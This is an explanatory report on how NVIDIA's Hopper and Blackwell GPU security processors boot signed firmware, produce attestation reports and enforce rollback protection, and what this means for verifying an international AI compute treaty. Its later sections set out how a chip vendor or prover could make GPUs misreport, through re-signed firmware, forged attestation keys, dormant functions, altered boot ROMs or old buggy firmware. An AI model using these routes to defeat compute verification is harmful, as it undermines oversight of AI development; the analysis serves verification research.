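# Who Signs and Updates the Firmware of AI Chip Security Processors

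## How a GPU starts its signed firmware and reports it

Data-center AI chips contain small processors that run firmware, low-level software that sits below the operating system and drivers. On NVIDIA's recent GPUs, some of these processors handle security. They run only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature, and they can produce an attestation, a signed report of what the chip is running. NVIDIA built this for cloud customers who want to check the machines they rent.

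States could use the same reports to check an AI treaty. One state, the prover, would own the chips, and the verifier, perhaps another state or an inspection body, would request a report from each chip. The verifier may also distrust the chip's vendor, because the vendor answers to its home government. The vendor wrote and signed the firmware that produces the report, and published the values the verifier checks the report against. How far the verifier can trust the report then depends on exactly how the chip starts its firmware and what the report contains.

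### Hashes, signatures and fused keys

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which NVIDIA's GPUs use during startup, always produces 384 bits, or 48 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-384 hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of a firmware image's hash can therefore check the whole image, even if it is many megabytes long. When a chip records the hash of its firmware or of a configuration setting, the recorded value is called a measurement.

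A hash carries no information about who made the file. Vendors use digital signatures for that. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. In RSA, the scheme that NVIDIA uses for the images described below, the public key consists of a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent $e$. The private key is another exponent, $d$. To sign a file, the signer hashes it, pads the hash to a number $m$ smaller than $N$, and computes

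$s = m^d \bmod N$.

Anyone with the public key can verify the signature $s$ by checking whether $s^e \bmod N$ equals $m$. With RSA-3072, $N$ is 3,072 bits long, and no published method can forge a signature of that length without the private key. For firmware, the vendor's private key is the signing key, and whoever holds it decides what the chips will run.

A chip applies these checks in a chain, with each piece of firmware checking the signature on the next before starting it. The first piece, which nothing earlier can check, is the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes into the silicon. *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (Kannisto, 2024), an overview from the chip maker Qualcomm, calls such code "literally part of the fabric of each chip". Neither the chip's owner nor its vendor can update it. Every later check depends on the boot ROM working correctly, which makes it a root of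 trust.

The boot ROM also needs a way to check that a public key is the right one. Manufacturers can store the key or its hash in fuses, which are switches in the silicon that the factory sets permanently. A whole RSA-3072 key would take more than 3,000 fuses, while a hash of it takes a few hundred. Huawei documents the hash procedure for its Kunpeng server CPU. The boot ROM reads the root public key from the header of the firmware file, hashes it, and compares the result with the value in the fuses. It goes on to check signatures only if the two match. The key can ship openly with the firmware because a substitute key would have the wrong hash. Gupta (2025), in conference slides on secure boot, lists a fused hash of the root key as one option.

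### Startup on Hopper and Blackwell

Three microcontrollers matter on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and the later Blackwell generation. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the on-chip root of trust. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the GPU and manages its resources. SEC2, a second security processor, decrypts and checks data arriving from the CPU, among other tasks.

NVIDIA publishes overviews of how the components work together but keeps nearly all of the firmware closed, so the fullest public account is a reconstruction by Gu, Valdez and colleagues in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for MLSys 2026. They instrumented the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver on an H100 server, intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They could see messages enter the chip, but not the code that handles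 them. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a Linux kernel documentation page for developers of the open-source nova-core driver, describes the same startup from the driver's side.

Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate chip that controls the board's flash memory and starts first when the power comes on. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. It checks and loads the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's own boot ROM then checks again. An NVIDIA engineer explained this arrangement in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, and considered the external chip the more fundamental of the two because it comes up first and starts everything else.

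The FSP doesn't wait for the host computer. By the time the driver loads, it has finished its own startup, and the rest goes as follows:

1. The driver polls a register on the GPU until it shows that the FSP is ready.
2. The driver puts two firmware images into ordinary, unprotected system memory. One is a small first-stage image called the FMC. The other is the main GSP firmware.
3. The driver sends the FSP a "Chain of Trust" message. It contains the memory address of the FMC, the FMC's SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3072 public key, a signature, and the location of the GSP's startup settings.
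4. The FSP copies the FMC, checks the signature against the key and the hash, and starts the FMC if the check succeeds.
5. The FMC sets aside memory on the GPU, copies the main GSP firmware into it, checks that firmware's authenticity and integrity, and points the GSP at its first instruction.

(Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code on the GSP that an update can change. The kernel documentation has "Falcon Microcontroller".)

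The driver only delivers the firmware images. It runs on the host machine, which the prover controls, and the images are stored in memory that the prover can alter. This does little harm, because an altered image fails the check. In step 4, the FSP must fetch the image before checking it. Otherwise, the host could swap the image between the check and the fetch.

The public documentation does not fully explain how the FSP checks that the public key it receives is NVIDIA's. The key arrives in the same message as the firmware image, so an attacker could sign a malicious image with their own key and send both, and the signature would be valid. To prevent this, the FSP has to compare the key with something fixed in the chip, presumably a hash in fuses, as on Huawei's CPU. The Linux kernel documentation describes a check against "the provided public key" but does not mention such a comparison.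 NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), comes closest to confirming it. The paper mentions a fused key and the on-die root of trust together as the means of verifying the GPU's identity and firmware, but does not make clear whether one key is used for both. It does state that the GPU executes only firmware NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware blocks any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

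On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had much more to do. It extracted code from the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware in flash memory, and directed SEC2 through a boot sequence in which SEC2's boot ROM checked a loader, which then started the GSP firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes another image in the same flash that checked the firmware of other controllers after each reset.

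### How updates arrive

Some of the firmware on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU comes from flash memory on the board and some comes with the driver, according to a reply in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

The machine's operator changes what is in flash by installing a firmware package. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026), which covers NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers, lists about 11 minutes for updating the whole GPU tray. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, one package updates all the components on that tray in parallel, including the VBIOS and the external roots of trust. So the external chip that checks the FSP's firmware also runs updatable firmware, and NVIDIA supplies the firmware for both.

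The operator downloads the package from NVIDIA's support portal and installs it with NVIDIA's update tool or through a standard management interface. The operator can do this remotely, over the network connection of the server's management controller. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the GPU tray needs only a cold reset of the system before new firmware takes effect, while the external root of trust needs someone to cut the mains power, either by unplugging every power supply or by switching off the power at an external power unit.

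GSP firmware, by contrast, comes with the driver. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, written for driver version 575.64, the firmware files are in a folder named after the driver version, and the firmware has the same version number as the driver. The later 595.80 driver packs the files into loadable kernel modules, as NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* describes. The small first-stage image also comes with the driver. An earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports finding it as a prebuilt binary in the driver's source code.

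The driver supplies both images when it starts the GSP, so installing a new driver also updates the firmware. Reinstalling an old driver restores the old firmware unless rollback protection blocks the outdated version.

| Firmware | Where it comes from | What checks it at startup | How a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash on the board | External root of trust (if present), then the FSP's boot ROM | Firmware package |
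| VBIOS | Flash on the board | External root of trust (if present); on-chip checks not publicly detailed | Firmware package |
| First-stage GSP image (FMC) | Driver | FSP | Driver release |
| Main GSP firmware | Driver | First-stage GSP image | Driver release |
| SEC2 firmware | Not publicly known | Probably the GSP | Not publicly known |

The SEC2 row is based on a 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues, who infer that the GSP checks SEC2's firmware against an embedded NVIDIA key and state that how this firmware is provisioned and updated is unknown. One hint comes from *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a 2023 slide deck by the engineers Rogers of NVIDIA and Delignat-Lavaud of Microsoft, which lists code for "engines such as security enclaves" among the contents of the driver package. SEC2 may well be one of those engines.

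On both routes NVIDIA decides which images a GPU will accept, and the operator decides when to install them. Under a treaty the operator would be the prover, or a company in the prover's territory, so a changed update could reach the prover's chips only if someone on the prover's side installed it. This safeguard is limited because operators who want bug fixes or support for new software have to keep installing what NVIDIA releases, and they can't read most of it.

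### How the GPU reports what it runs

Signature checks at startup limit which firmware can run, but they don't show anyone outside the machine which of the many signed versions is running, or with which settings. Attestation provides that information. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, it is part of confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU encrypts its traffic and denies the machine's owner access to the customer's data. The customer runs checking software inside a protected virtual machine, and this software does roughly what a treaty verifier would have to do. Gu and colleagues traced its steps on the H100.

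NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the fuses of each GPU at the factory. It also issues a certificate for the key, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

During startup the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, and it later signs its reports with the private half. In Gu and colleagues' 2026 account the GPU computes this pair from a fused secret together with measurements of specific firmware. In outline,

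attestation key = $f$(fused secret, hash of firmware),

so a change in the measured firmware produces a different key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the new attestation key, which ties the report to this particular chip.

The input to that function affects whether a verifier could notice a firmware update from a change in the attestation key. If the input includes firmware, a verifier who kept a record of the old key would see a new one after an update to the measured firmware. In Gu and colleagues' 2025 version, the GPU instead measures certain security fuses, set at manufacture, and derives the key from those, so an update could leave the key unchanged. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* suggests that firmware is an input on a different product, the BlueField-3 network processor, where one certificate contains a SHA-384 hash of the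 hardware configuration and the first mutable code, and another contains a hash of the runtime firmware. The BlueField-3 is not a GPU, however, so the question remains open for Hopper.

To check a GPU, the software first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies its attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies those for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain. It then verifies the signatures up to the root and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the server gives the status of device identity certificates in real time. By revoking a certificate, NVIDIA can therefore make a GPU that previously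 passed the check fail it, without changing the GPU itself.

Next the software requests the report, using a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component. Its metadata identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides show what the hashes cover:

- fuses that NVIDIA sets at manufacture, including those that enable debugging and those that revoke old microcode
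- the firmware in flash
- the microcode that comes with the driver
- hardware settings from startup, such as the firewalls on the PCIe connection to the CPU
- states that can change while the GPU runs, for instance whether an engine is in secure mode

Each hash is checked against an expected value from a reference manifest, which NVIDIA calls a Reference Integrity Manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service, the company generates these manifests as part of each driver and VBIOS build, signs them and hosts them. A check needs two manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, because the two are released separately. Anyone can request the list of manifests. The internet standards body IETF reproduces part of it in a wiki page, *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, with one entry for driver 535.104.05 on the Hopper chip and another for a particular VBIOS build.

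The checking software verifies each manifest's signature through the manifest's own certificate chain, then compares the 64 records with the allowed values. A mismatch means the GPU is not in an expected state, and the check fails. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU into its ready state and start running programs.

A passing report does not cover all the software on the machine. The developer who opened the forum thread on "driver" measurements had compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and the check against the manifest still passed. According to the reply, the "driver" manifest covers the GPU firmware that the driver delivers, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver program on the CPU. To catch a modified driver, the customer needs a separate attestation from the CPU. Neither of NVIDIA's lists of measured items includes the customer's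 own program. For a treaty verifier to learn from the GPU whether it had spent a month training a large model, firmware signed by NVIDIA would have to observe and record that.

The procedure also depends on NVIDIA in other ways. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a remote attestation service that does the whole comparison and returns a signed verdict, but a verifier that distrusts NVIDIA is unlikely to want this. Running the comparison locally only partly removes the dependence, because the local check that Intel's Trust Authority service offers for NVIDIA GPUs still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA, as Intel notes. NVIDIA's notice for the manifest service also states that it collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity. A verifier that used the service in the ordinary way would therefore tell NVIDIA which of the prover's chips it was inspecting and when.

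### What NVIDIA has not documented

Public sources differ on which processor produces the report. Gu and colleagues found that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's talk gave the job to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents give it to SEC2. The engineer in the forum thread on SEC2 said that the GSP's "Attestation partition" signs the message. Gu and colleagues mostly follow the patents and write that only SEC2 can access the Device Identity Key, yet they also link that key's certificate to the GSP's boot ROM. These statements may describe different stages of one process or different generations of hardware, but outsiders can't tell from the public record.

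Gu and colleagues think that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both lie inside the boundary that the user trusts. This seems right for a cloud customer, who has decided to trust NVIDIA. A treaty verifier has not made that decision, and would want to know which firmware images could report a false measurement or misuse the identity key, so that it could examine those images or insist that they stay unchanged. If SEC2 does the signing, its firmware image matters most, and nobody has described how that image is updated.

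The sources also disagree about SEC2's role in startup. The forum engineer placed SEC2 last in the startup order, after the GSP. The kernel documentation describes GSP startup on Hopper and Blackwell without SEC2. Gu and colleagues concluded from NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell onward, much as the FSP does, but they tested only H100s and did not observe this on a Blackwell chip. Blackwell may support both paths, with nova-core using only one.

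Outsiders also have little chance of settling such questions by reading the firmware. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides list "Encrypted Firmware" among the security features, and where firmware is encrypted, a verifier could hash an image without seeing what it does. Probing the GPU from outside has limits too. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values, but no public document explains what most registers do.

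### AMD and Huawei

AMD makes similar claims for its accelerators, but in much more general terms. According to product text reproduced by the cloud provider Hot Aisle, AMD's MI355X helps "ensure only trusted firmware runs" and can verify that the hardware is authentic. This is consistent with signed firmware and some form of attestation, but the text doesn't give the startup order, list the measurements, or identify who publishes the expected values. AMD continues to update the firmware of its chips after sale. For example, AMD (2026) published release notes in May for a numbered MI300X firmware release.

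Huawei's most specific documentation on startup covers its Kunpeng chips, and Huawei (2025) is a general white paper on the security of the company's computing infrastructure. Kunpeng is a CPU, so its startup doesn't establish how Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators work. If Ascend chips follow the same design, a fused hash ties them to Huawei's signing key, and a distrustful verifier would worry about the Chinese government because Huawei is based in China.

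## What the firmware signer can change, and how rollback protection works

If NVIDIA wanted a chip to misreport, it could change the firmware, the manifest of expected values, the certificate for the GPU's identity key, or the silicon. A verifier that kept its own records would notice some of these changes, but others would not show up in the report.

Suppose two states agree to limit how much computation they use to train AI models, and choose one firmware version for the prover's GPUs. The main image of this firmware has the hash $H_1$. The firmware counts each GPU's calculations and puts the total in the GPU's report. This counter is hypothetical, and NVIDIA's documentation describes nothing like it. Later the vendor wants some of these GPUs to report too low a total, either to help the prover or because its home government has told it to.

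Its chances depend partly on how the verifier checks. A *manifest verifier* fetches the expected values from NVIDIA's manifest service, as NVIDIA's own software does. A *list verifier* recorded the expected hashes when the states made their agreement, and it rejects all others, including any NVIDIA publishes later. Both need NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that a report comes from a real GPU.

According to the IETF wiki page, users can download manifests from the same service, so the list verifier can save them and get its hashes from them. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software tells users of the local checking tool to specify the correct manifest file, so the tool apparently accepts a saved copy. Calculating the hashes independently looks harder. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked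 how to reproduce them without querying a GPU, and the reply gave no method. A careful verifier would probably copy the values from a manifest and confirm them on a GPU it had bought itself.

The table shows what each verifier would see in five cases and separates what NVIDIA or outside researchers have documented for Hopper from what is only inferred.

| What the vendor does | Manifest verifier sees | List verifier sees | Documented for Hopper | Inferred |
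|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Signs new firmware $H_2$ and publishes a matching manifest | Pass | Mismatch: $H_2$ instead of $H_1$ | Signing, manifests and the comparison | Reuse of an old version number |
| (b) Alters a lower layer so that it reports $H_1$ for a changed upper layer | Pass, if the manifest allows the altered layer | Mismatch in the lower layer's hash, and probably a new attestation key | The startup chain, and a firmware identifier in the certificate | Which layer measures which |
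| (c) Certifies a key held outside any real chip | Pass | Pass, unless it also recorded each GPU's identity key | NVIDIA issues the identity certificates | That software holding such a key would pass |
| (d) Uses a dormant function or a setting | Pass, unless the setting has its own measurement | Same as the manifest verifier | Some settings change without an update, and GPUs measure some configuration | Any dormant function, and which settings escape measurement |
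| (e) Alters the boot ROM at manufacture | Pass | Pass | The boot ROM runs first, and no update can change it | What an altered boot ROM could conceal |

### New firmware with a matching manifest

In route (a), the vendor rewrites the counter, signs the new image and publishes a manifest that allows its hash, $H_2$. The steps are the same as for an ordinary release.

$H_2$ would pass the manifest verifier's checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's checking software returns, and the relevant ones would all be positive: the manifest signatures would verify, each manifest's version would match the version from the GPU, and the measurements would match. The only visible difference would be a new version number, but the vendor chooses that too, so it could build $H_2$ under the old number and replace the manifest on its server. A verifier without a copy of the old manifest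 could not then detect the change.

The list verifier rejects the GPU because it receives $H_2$ instead of $H_1$. The hash doesn't show whether the new image contains a false counter or a bug fix, and honest updates will cause the same mismatch. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists six releases numbered from 25.04.3 to 26.07.2, apparently by year and month, although the last included no fixes for the GPU tray. Someone would have to examine each changed image before the verifier added its hash to the list.

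### An altered layer below the measured firmware

Route (b) is meant to keep $H_2$ out of the report. On Hopper, the small first-stage image loads and checks the main GSP firmware. It may also record the main firmware's hash, though no public source states which component takes which measurement. The vendor could alter the first-stage image so that it loads the firmware with the false counter but records $H_1$.

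The first-stage image also has a hash, however, which is $L_1$ before the change and $L_2$ after. The FSP checks this image before the image runs, so it can record $L_2$ before the altered code can affect the record. The list verifier then finds $L_2$ where its list has $L_1$, provided that the list covers every layer and not only the main firmware. The manifest verifier passes the GPU if the vendor has published a manifest that allows $L_2$.

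The vendor could also alter the FSP's firmware to hide $L_2$. But that firmware also has a hash, which the FSP's boot ROM or the external root of trust can record. Hiding a mismatch at one layer creates another in the layer below, until the vendor reaches the boot ROM.

A second trace may appear in the attestation key, which signs the reports. If the GPU derives the key from a fused secret and the hash of the first-stage image, the change gives

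$f(\text{fused secret}, L_2) \neq f(\text{fused secret}, L_1)$,

and a verifier that recorded the old public key will see a new one. The altered image can't prevent this, because the GPU has derived the key before the image starts.

Gu and colleagues gave two different accounts of whether Hopper uses firmware in this way. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company's software checks that the "FWID" in the GPU's certificate matches the attestation report. On the BlueField-3 network processor, NVIDIA uses the same abbreviation for certificate fields that contain firmware hashes. So Hopper's certificates probably contain a firmware hash too, which fits the account in which the key depends on firmware. The documentation doesn't show which layers the hash covers.

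All of this fails if the altered code can read the fused secret, because it could then compute the old key from $L_1$ and sign with it. Gu and colleagues say that only SEC2 can use the Device Identity Key, but do not specify whether this means SEC2's boot ROM alone or also its updatable firmware. If the updatable firmware can use the key, an altered version could certify an attestation key for any firmware hash the vendor chose, and only a measurement taken outside SEC2 would reveal the change.

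On boards with an external root of trust, the verifier has one more record. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the NVIDIA engineer explained that the external chip can attest to its own state and to the flash memory's contents "out-of-band", meaning over a connection that bypasses the GPU's driver. This would help with the FSP firmware and the VBIOS, but presumably not with the two GSP images, which come with the driver.

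### A certified key with no chip behind it

In route (c), the vendor leaves the firmware unchanged. It generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, issues an NVIDIA device certificate for it, and gives the private key to the prover. The prover writes a program that answers attestation requests with a report containing $H_1$ and a low total. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this, because the program can sign it like any other data.

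The program has to intercept the verifier's request, which a cooperative prover can arrange. Intel (2026) describes GPU attestation with the company's Trust Authority service, in which the evidence reaches the checking software through the GPU driver on the server. NVIDIA's attestation does not check that driver, so a modified one could forward the request to the program while the real GPU did something else. A separate attestation of the CPU might expose the modified driver if the verifier required that attestation and trusted the CPU's vendor.

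Both verifiers receive a valid certificate chain and the correct hashes, so a hash list can't help here. The list verifier would do better to record the identity certificate of every GPU at installation. A freshly certified key would then belong to no GPU in its inventory.

Even with that inventory, software could impersonate a listed GPU if it had a copy of the GPU's Device Identity Key. The factory could keep such a copy if its equipment generates the key and sends it to the chip. If the chip instead generates the key internally and never releases it, the vendor has no copy to use.

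None of this is known to have happened. It follows from NVIDIA's position as the only issuer of the certificates.

### Dormant functions and changed settings

A hash identifies an image but doesn't describe what the image does. In route (d), the vendor built a hidden function into the firmware before the states agreed on it, or knows of a bug that has the same effect. The GPU runs normally until its driver sends a particular command, then the counter stops counting some of the work. The report still correctly contains $H_1$, so neither verifier sees a change.

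Only examining the code could reveal such a function, and there is a lot to examine. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the connection between the driver and the GSP, and they needed encodings from NVIDIA's software development kit just to name them.

Changing settings can also change the firmware's behavior without changing its hash. The Linux kernel documentation describes Product Reconfiguration Control, an interface that the FSP offers for reading and changing the GPU's configuration "without firmware updates". Each setting has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which the GPU stores and applies on later startups. The settings include memory error correction, the configuration of the links between GPUs, and confidential computing mode. If firmware $H_1$ had a setting that turned the counter off, the vendor or the prover could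 use it without an update.

Whether the verifiers would notice depends on whether the setting has its own measurement. Some configuration is measured. NVIDIA's Python troubleshooting guide lists "devtools mode", a mode for developers, as one possible cause of a measurement mismatch, and the checking software also reports whether the GPU's debug facilities are on. NVIDIA also burns fuses on some Hopper GPUs to disable faulty memory channels, and it said in an advisory that this had changed their measurements and made attestation fail under several older drivers. But NVIDIA has published no list of which FSP settings change a measurement, so to check a given setting, a verifier would have to switch it on a test GPU and compare the reports.

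The names NVIDIA uses suggest that it also signs separate debug firmware and can issue tokens that unlock functions on production hardware. Its guide to updating GB200 racks (NVIDIA, 2025) names the packages "prod-signed" and has an entry on factory resets after the use of a debug token. An example in NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX H100/H200 shows a failed installation of a package named "dbg-signed". None of this shows that debug firmware or a token would let a GPU report $H_1$ falsely.

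### A boot ROM altered at the factory

In route (e), the vendor changes the boot ROM, the only code that nothing on the chip checks. An altered boot ROM could start firmware with the false counter while recording $H_1$, or derive the attestation key that $H_1$ would have produced. Both verifiers would receive a correct report with a valid certificate. NVIDIA issues the device identity certificates, so it could also issue one for a GPU with an altered boot ROM.

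The vendor can do this only to chips it has not yet made, because it would have to change the design and manufacture a separate batch. Chips that the verifier counted and sealed before the agreement are safe from a later change of this kind, but the verifier has no such assurance about replacements and new purchases.

The verifier would have to inspect the silicon to find an altered boot ROM. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a survey of ways to check such treaties, gives untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges for verification built into chips. It lists comparing a scan of a chip's physical layout with its design files among the open research problems. The comparison would also require the vendor to hand over the design files and the verifier to confirm that they contained no hidden function.

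Routes (c), (d) and (e) therefore get past a hash list. The list is still worth keeping, because (a) and (b) are the easiest routes for a vendor that decides to cheat after the GPUs are in place. The vendor already makes and signs releases, and these two routes don't require planning before manufacture.

### Levers other than the firmware signature

NVIDIA can also affect the verifier's result without signing any firmware.

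The root certificate matters most because whoever controls its private key can authorize new intermediate authorities, and through them certify new identity keys or new manifests. A verifier can't ask for chips certified by another authority, at least for the external roots of trust. NVIDIA states that all external roots of trust carry certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and that it does not support alternatives.

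Revoking a certificate turns a pass into a failure. NVIDIA's certificate status service has covered certificates for H100 devices and for driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023, according to the service's *Releases* page. If NVIDIA revokes a device certificate, it recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If it revokes a manifest's certificate, that driver or VBIOS version is "no longer usable", and the user has to switch to another version.

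In the example, NVIDIA could revoke the manifest that contains $H_1$. Every GPU still running the agreed firmware would then fail the manifest verifier's check, and both states would come under pressure to accept $H_2$. The list verifier could ignore the revocation, because it no longer needs the manifest. A revoked device certificate would be harder to ignore, because NVIDIA might have revoked it after someone stole the GPU's key, and the verifier could not easily tell this from a political decision.

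NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which in X.509, the standard certificate format, is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's software shows a separate warning for a hold, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the manifest status of each supported combination of hardware and software. A hold would let NVIDIA cast doubt on the agreed version for a few weeks and then withdraw the warning.

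Even if NVIDIA does nothing, its manifest certificates expire. Intel reproduces a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs whose device certificates run until the end of the year 9999, but the certificates for their VBIOS and driver manifests expire in October and December 2027. The common edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users with an expired manifest certificate to update to a newer version. An agreement that relied on NVIDIA's manifests could remain in force for years after their certificates expired, unless NVIDIA kept issuing new ones for the old firmware.

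NVIDIA announced that from August 15, 2025 its manifest, certificate status and remote attestation services would require a key from an NVIDIA account, and that it would limit the rate of requests without one. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* page confirms that this affects local checks too. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* page describes a product that stores manifests and certificate status on the customer's premises, but only under an agreement with NVIDIA. The company could therefore slow down or refuse a particular verifier. The verifier could protect itself by saving manifests, but any certificate statuses it saved would go out of date.

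NVIDIA can also change any FSP settings that the driver can change, because it writes its own driver and could include the change in an ordinary release. The operator may be able to change them too, since the Linux kernel documentation describes the message format, but the documentation does not specify which settings need NVIDIA's authorization.

Finally, verifiers depend on NVIDIA to explain unexpected results. After the memory repairs, NVIDIA asked users to upgrade to driver 550.127.05 or later and to refer their security teams to its advisory as confirmation that the failures were harmless. A list verifier checking a repaired GPU would have to add the new hash on NVIDIA's word, move to the newer driver and give up $H_1$, or reject a GPU that was probably honest.

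### Why old signed firmware is dangerous

A prover can also do harm without the vendor's help, by going back to an older version of the firmware.

Suppose the agreed firmware is version 3, and version 2 had a bug that let host software reset the counter. The vendor fixed the bug but can't take back its signature on version 2, so a chip that checks only the signature will still run any saved copy. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a page about its DRIVE chips for cars, gives the same reason for blocking old binaries.

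The list verifier would detect version 2 from its hash if the reports were still reliable. But a worse bug in version 2 could let the prover extract the fused secret from which the GPU derives its attestation key. The prover could then install version 2 once, copy the secret, and afterwards forge reports containing $H_1$. The chip itself therefore needs rollback protection, which makes it refuse the old image.

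Revoking a manifest is a weaker form of rollback protection. Manifest verifiers will reject the old firmware version, but the GPU can still run it.

### How a chip stores its minimum version

NVIDIA has not published the details for its data-center GPUs. The clearest public description is CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own designs. Each firmware image contains a security version number, which the signature covers. The chip stores a minimum in one-time fuses, and an image may start only if

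$v_{\text{image}} \geq v_{\text{minimum}}$.

The security version number is separate from the ordinary version number. A vendor can publish many releases with the same security version number and raise it only after fixing a serious flaw.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, and this limits how the chip can store the minimum. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so going from 3 to 4 would mean resetting two fuses. The chip can't do that. If it burned the one missing fuse, the result would be 111, or 7. Caliptra instead burns one more bit for each step:

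- a minimum of 3 is 0111
- a minimum of 4 is 1111

Nobody can lower a minimum version number stored in fuses, and 32 bits limit it to 32. The specification recommends storing each bit in three fuses and counting it as burned if any of them reads 1, because a fuse is much more likely to get stuck at 0 than to change to 1 by itself.

Only the boot ROM may burn these fuses, and only after it authenticates a signed image or manifest that specifies a higher minimum version. An attacker who takes over the running firmware can't raise the minimum. The signer can raise it by releasing such an image, but someone still has to install the image.

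Another fuse turns rollback protection off. CHIPS Alliance intends it for development and manufacturing and warns against ever setting it on production devices. A verifier of Caliptra-based chips would want to know whether the factory had burned this fuse, because if so, the chip would accept every old signed image.

### Raising the minimum from 3 to 4

Rollback protection can also block the firmware version the states agreed on. Suppose the agreed firmware, with hash $H_1$, has security version number 3, and the GPU works like Caliptra.

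1. The GPU's fuses contain a minimum of 3. The agreed firmware has 3, so it starts.
2. The vendor releases new firmware with hash $H_2$, security version number 4, and an instruction to raise the minimum to 4.
3. The operator installs it on one GPU, by mistake or to get a bug fix. At the next startup, the boot ROM checks the signature, sees that 4 is at least 3, and burns one more bit.
4. The list verifier finds $H_2$ in the report and asks the prover to reinstall the agreed firmware.
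5. The prover does so. The signature is valid, but 3 is less than 4, and the boot ROM refuses to start the image.

The GPU still works with the new firmware, but it can never again run the firmware that the treaty requires. Selling the GPU wouldn't help, because under Caliptra's rules the minimum version number still applies after a change of owner. The two states also can't fix the required firmware themselves, because changing its version number from 3 to 4 would invalidate the signature.

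The vendor could restore the GPU by signing the same code again with the number 4. This image would have a third hash, $H_3$, and the states would have to verify that only the number had changed. If they could not read the firmware, they would again have to trust the vendor. An agreement that fixes a firmware version therefore also has to address the minimum.

The lockout in step 5 happens only because the new release raised the minimum. For some components, Caliptra lets the signer set the security version number and the minimum separately, so a release can have security version number 10 and a minimum of 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 usable. In the example, a release with security version number 4 and a minimum of 3 would have let the operator go back. The signer doesn't have this choice for Caliptra's own core firmware, because the boot ROM raises the minimum to match when it authenticates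 an image with a higher number. A single trial startup is therefore enough to lock out images with lower numbers.

NVIDIA's other products use more than one arrangement. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes fuses on its Jetson modules (small computers for robots and other devices) that software can burn, much as in the example. For firmware that it owns on DRIVE chips, NVIDIA burns the minimum into fuses on its own production line, and software can't program those fuses. It stores the number in ordinary binary, which works when the factory sets the value once.

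The difference matters for a treaty. If software can burn the fuses, one update could stop GPUs already in a data center from accepting the agreed firmware. If only the factory can set the minimum version, installed GPUs would keep accepting version 3 indefinitely, but replacements made after the minimum is raised might reject it. If they did, a prover with a few thousand failed GPUs to replace would need a new agreed version.

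### NVIDIA's rule for HGX Hopper firmware

NVIDIA publishes one rollback limit for Hopper, which applies to the HGX, the board of GPUs that it supplies for building into servers. NVIDIA says customers who use its confidential computing features with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, because such a rollback is "not supported".

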